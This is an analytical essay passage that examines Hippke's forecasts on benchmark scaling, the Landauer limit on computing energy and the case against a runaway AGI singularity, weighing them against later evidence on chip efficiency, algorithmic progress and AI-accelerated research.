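Here *Q* is the accuracy, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, and *C* is the training compute. *A* and *α* are constants for each test. If every tenfold increase in compute halves the right-hand side, a score that starts at 2% rises to 14%, 38%, 61%, 78%, 88% and then 94%. The rise speeds up at first, then is nearly straight, then levels off. Someone who saw only a few neighbouring points could place the test in any of three of Hippke's groups.

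The formula also predicted new results well. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to their smaller training runs and used it to forecast the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of two percentage points across 12 tests. Forecasts that used loss as an intermediate step, as Finnveden's had, were about three times less accurate. However, that comparison used models with a constant number of tokens per parameter, whereas the number varied across GPT-3's eight versions.

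Other work is less encouraging about forecasts for individual tests. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used small models to predict two much larger ones on eight tests, and came close on four. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks keep improving, some level off and some get worse, so differences like those Hippke saw can be real. The neural network trained for that paper predicted accuracy on 66 tasks without assuming a particular curve, and its average error was 1.99%, against 3.56% for S-curves.

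Scores are even harder to predict on a test where small models score zero, because there is no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by giving the models hints, measuring how accuracy depends on the amount of help and the scale of the model, and using the pattern to forecast the score without help. This method might predict some of the jumps that Hippke's reader worried about.

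Changes in training remain a problem for all these forecasts. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, loss is a good guide to ability as long as the training data stay the same. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with almost identical loss can differ substantially on tests. Developers change their data with nearly every new model. Hippke's extrapolation could at best have described a larger GPT-3 trained in the same way, and nobody was building such a model by the time models reached human level on HellaSwag.

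## Energy limits on computing and the case against a runaway takeoff

A larger language model costs more to train, and part of that cost is electricity. In *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* (2020), Hippke argued that chips were approaching a physical limit on how little energy they can use. Once they reach it, computing will stop getting cheaper, and AI will improve only as fast as people find better algorithms. Hippke thought this might bring another "AI winter", a period in which progress slows. In a later post, Hippke used the same limit to argue that AI might never improve itself far beyond human ability.

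### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit can be in either of two states, so its entropy, a measure of how many states are possible, is *k* ln 2. Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Erasing the bit means setting the cell to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves one possible state and an entropy of zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2. At temperature *T* they do this by absorbing at least this much heat:

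*kT* ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K × 300 K × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J

Cooling the chip lowers the figure but saves no energy overall, because even with an ideal refrigerator, pumping the heat out takes at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy only for erasing a bit, not for moving one. The LessWrong post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy.

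Ordinary chips constantly erase bits. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so a 0 doesn't reveal which input produced it. Reversible computing avoids this erasure by keeping enough information to run every step backwards, but it needs more memory and is usually slower. In principle, such a machine could use less energy than the Landauer limit allows an ordinary one. Hippke thought it unclear whether anyone could build a practical version. In the discussion under *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the LessWrong author jacob_cannel described the field as little more than one researcher and some graduate students. The field's small size could mean that the problem is very hard, or that few people have tried to solve it.

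### How close the chips of 2020 were

Hippke calculated that a transistor in the best chips of 2020 used 1,175 times the Landauer limit each time it switched. Computers had become more energy-efficient by 15 orders of magnitude over the previous eight decades, and at that average rate chips would close the remaining gap of three orders of magnitude in about 16 years. Hippke expected chips to reach the limit in about 20 years if chipmakers kept shrinking transistors as they had been doing, or to stop becoming more efficient after only ten if realistic chips have to stay well above the limit.

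There is a good argument for the shorter period. According to jacob_cannel, a conventional chip needs around 50 times the Landauer limit to store and switch bits reliably, because heat can flip a bit stored with too little energy. The gap in 2020 would then have been a factor of 24 instead of 1,175, and chips that halve their energy use every two years would close it in about nine years. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that a chip could recover most of the energy that represents a bit when it erases that bit. Physics allows this, but conventional chips don't do it, so the factor of 50 may well be a real barrier for the kind of chip Hippke had in mind.

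### What a euro of electricity can buy

Hippke's worked example was GPT-3, whose training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Hippke assumed V100 graphics processors, each performing 7 trillion FLOP per second at 300 watts, and electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour:

(3 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s) × 300 W ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³ J ≈ 3.6 million kWh

That comes to about $350,000, or 7% of the $5 million Hippke gave as the market price of the computing. The real electricity bill was probably lower, because seven trillion is roughly the V100's speed with 64-bit numbers, and the chip can be up to 16 times as fast with the 16-bit numbers common in AI training.

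Hippke estimated that a computer at the Landauer limit could perform 10²² FLOP per euro of electricity, treating euros and dollars as equal. One euro buys 10 kWh, or 3.6 × 10⁷ joules, enough to erase about 1.2 × 10²⁸ bits. The estimate therefore implies about 1.2 million bit erasures per FLOP.

This number reflects how people built chips in 2020 and isn't a physical requirement. Hippke acknowledged that designers could reduce the number of switches per FLOP if they accepted lower speed, since chips devote large areas to memory caches that only make them faster. One reader checked the figure against a PlayStation 5, which performs about 10 trillion FLOP per second on 200 watts. At the Landauer limit, the same power would erase about seven billion bits per operation, a gap of roughly ten orders of magnitude. The reader attributed about six of those orders to the number of switches per FLOP.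 Another reader thought a million erasures per operation seemed excessive.

It is far too high. Adding two *n*-bit numbers and discarding the originals erases only *n* bits, and *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* puts the minimum for multiplying two 8-bit numbers at less than 16 erasures.

Hippke's figure also doesn't fit the rest of the post. At 10²² FLOP per euro, a million euros would buy about 33,000 times the compute used to train GPT-3, and a billion euros would buy about 33 million times that compute. Yet Hippke imagined scaling up by a factor of 1,000, to a GPT-4 and perhaps a GPT-5, before developers would need new algorithms or an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The factor of 1,000 is just the gap in switching energy. It leaves out larger budgets and the V100's lower efficiency compared with the 2020 chips that Hippke had measured against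 the limit. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025 without using any computer close to the limit.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, based their energy limit on the arithmetic operation rather than the transistor. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one has to erase eight bits, and they allowed about two more for intermediate steps. At ten erasures per FLOP, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. They put 2025 chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves 6.5 orders of magnitude. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about two of those seem possible with current chip technology.

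Converting everything to the same units shows how far apart the two limits are:

| | FLOP per joule | FLOP per euro, at 10 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| V100, as in Hippke's example | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Chips in 2025 (Davidson and colleagues) | 10¹³ | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Hippke's limit | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10²² |
| Current chip technology at its best (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10²² |
| Landauer limit with ten erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |

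The rows are only roughly comparable, because an operation on 8-bit numbers takes much less work than one on 64-bit numbers. That difference explains a lot of the improvement since the V100. Engineers used shorter numbers to reduce the number of switches per FLOP, which Hippke's estimate held fixed, so ordinary chips will probably pass a limit that he believed was physical.

Developers can also use more energy. A reader of Hippke's post estimated that all computers in the United States consume around 10 gigawatts and that the sunlight falling on the country supplies 100,000 times as much. Davidson and colleagues arrived at the same factor for the whole world. They assumed that AI's share of electricity could grow 100-fold and that solar power could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. More energy wouldn't make a computation cheaper, so it doesn't address Hippke's point about cost,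 but it would let a richer economy afford far more computing.

### The argument against a singularity

In *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, Hippke examined the fastest kind of takeoff, in which an AGI uses each improvement to itself to make the next and leaves human intelligence far behind. Hippke thought this idea depended on hidden assumptions, and set out two opposing ones.

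The first is that the Landauer limit holds and reversible computing is impractical, so that 10²² FLOP will always cost about one euro. The second is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Hippke listed several reasons for this:

- Some steps of a task have to wait for others. If 5% of the work cannot run in parallel, 19 machines finish it ten times as fast, and no number of machines can make it 20 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law.
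- Running a chip faster raises its power use more than proportionally.
- Copies of an agent get in each other's way or have to wait, just as nine women cannot produce a baby in one month.
- Better algorithms must reach a limit at some point.

Hippke gave the first assumption a probability of 90% and the second about 80%. The probability that both hold is 72% if they are independent, and between 70% and 80% however they are related. But the 90% covers the price per FLOP as well as the physics. One reader was willing to accept 90% for the physics, but saw less than a 1% chance that the price is a fundamental limit, because the calculation relies on current technology.

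In a toy example, an AGI with an intelligence of 200 points runs on one kilowatt, and each gain of a few points takes ten times the power. If "a few" means five, a gigawatt data centre would raise the AGI to only 230 points. Hippke concluded that exponential growth would probably break down before a singularity.

The two assumptions imply only that growth stops somewhere, which isn't enough to support that conclusion. Several readers asked why growth should stop near the human level. One said that an AI that doubled its ability only ten times beyond human intelligence, and could then beat people at every mental task as easily as AlphaZero beats them at chess, would still count as a singularity. Hippke's conclusion also depends on the probability that growth would stop early if both assumptions hold, which he doesn't estimate in the post. If that probability were 50%, the 72% would fall to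 36%.

An early stop looks natural in the toy example because 230 is only slightly more than 200 on the IQ scale. IQ only ranks people against each other, so a 30-point gap doesn't measure how much more an AI could do. Chess ratings also rise only with the logarithm of computing power, yet engines are far stronger than any human player. Another reader noted that gorillas have 56% as many cortical neurons as humans, yet a human is much more than twice as useful economically.

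Hippke answered that nobody knows whether anything much more intelligent than humans can exist. Human intelligence might be able to increase 1,000-fold, or it might level off just above the most intelligent people. This claim is more modest than the post's, because not knowing the limit gives no reason to think that intelligence is likely to level off early. Readers also gave reasons to think that intelligence can exceed ours. Evolution selected for many traits besides intelligence, could use only biological materials, and got stuck with poor designs such as the backward wiring of the retina. Even an AI no more intelligent than the best humans would transform the world if it ran 1,000 times as fast.

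### What the brain shows about energy

The human brain is evidence that intelligence doesn't need much energy. It runs on about 20 watts, so by the age of 20 it has used about 3 MWh. A reader argued that physics must therefore allow training a mind as capable as the most intelligent 20-year-old with that much energy. The reader estimated that the energy would cost at most $30. At Hippke's price it would cost about $300, which hardly weakens the argument.

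Hippke replied that a child doesn't start from nothing. DNA contains about 700 megabytes of information, which evolution accumulated over millions of years, and nobody knows how much of an adult's intelligence comes from DNA and how much from 20 years of learning. The reader answered that writing 700 megabytes into memory takes only about six picojoules at the Landauer limit. Evolution may have used many exajoules to find that information, but that doesn't affect how much energy an intelligent system must use.

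The reader is right about the physical limit, which was the subject of the post, but Hippke's reply matters for how hard AGI is to develop, because somebody has to find a good starting design. A single exajoule costs $28 billion at 10 cents per kWh, so a developer could not afford to repeat evolution's search. But engineers can use what they already know instead of random mutation, and once they have found the design, they can copy it for almost nothing.

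Existing chips are far less efficient than the physical limit, so running costs are a more practical test. At Hippke's energy price, a computer equal to a brain would cost $2 an hour to run if it used 1,000 times as much energy as the brain, and $20 an hour if it used 10,000 times as much. One reader claimed that even the 10,000-fold computer would cost less than the minimum wage in many countries, but $20 an hour is too high for that to be true.

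### Limits that might bind sooner

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2025) made a different physical argument. Arithmetic now takes very few of a chip's resources, but moving data from memory to where the arithmetic is done takes resources that grow with the square of the distance. For that reason, nearly all of a modern chip's area is memory. Dettmers holds that graphics processors stopped improving much in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, they have gained from one-off changes such as faster memory and 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and Dettmers thinks manufacturers have nearly run out of these.

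This is a better reason to expect a slowdown than the Landauer limit, because it concerns what engineers can build and explains why the many orders of magnitude left in theory may be out of reach. The gains from shorter numbers are limited, since a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more. Dettmers extends the argument to brains less convincingly, saying that human intelligence is at a physical boundary because a pregnant woman could not supply a larger brain with enough energy. A 100-megawatt data centre, however, uses as much power as five million brains.

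Dettmers also expected only one or two more years of scaling and argued that an AI could not set off runaway growth by improving itself, because steady improvement takes exponentially growing resources. Resources have continued to grow exponentially. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

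### Algorithms since 2020

Hippke based his forecast of an AI winter on the view that AI was improving mainly because developers used more computing power, and that doubling that power was often better than working on the algorithm. A reader disagreed at the time, pointing out that the Transformer was only three years old.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published evidence for the reader's side. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as Radar Digital also reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That limit is about 330 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

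The largest models may have used more. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong author Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of the year's models, and considered a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.0. That would be 1,000 times the figure for GPT-3, the full increase Hippke imagined for a computer at the Landauer limit.

Electricity was a small part of the cost even at this scale. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 100 million kWh on H100 processors, a common type since 2022, if they ran at 40% of their top speed and each drew 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment. At Hippke's price, that electricity would cost $10 million, a thousandth of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter.

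Some of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital. These gains also required computing power, since reinforcement learning uses it too.

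Kaplan's evidence undermines Hippke's claim that progress came mostly from computing power. But it doesn't show what would happen if computing power stopped growing, because researchers found the new algorithms while their computing power was growing fast. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. In this model, ten times as much labour with no extra computing power makes progress only 3.5 times as fast. A limit on cheap computing would therefore slow progress in algorithms as well.

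Some algorithms also work better at larger scales, so part of what looks like software progress would disappear if training runs stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months and training runs do not grow much in that time. Davidson is guessing about company practice and asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

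Self-improvement has become partly measurable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much Anthropic's own models speed up its research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI, while Tadepalli puts that share below 50% because Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power. Either way, the feedback loop that Hippke expected to break down has started, though a year or so of data is too little to tell how long it will last.

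Hippke's assumption that algorithms must reach a limit is almost certainly true, but its effect depends on how far away the limit is. Davidson and colleagues estimated that software could become about 13 orders of magnitude more efficient. They compared the 10²⁴ FLOP that they think a human brain performs while growing up with the 10²⁹ they expected GPT-6 to need. They added another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude to this gap of five, because people spend little of their childhood on focused study and because evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. They call this a rough research note, and the 10²⁹ figure already looks too high. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the same method gives 6 to 14 orders of magnitude. The low end is still a million-fold gain in efficiency, although nobody knows how much more intelligence that would produce.
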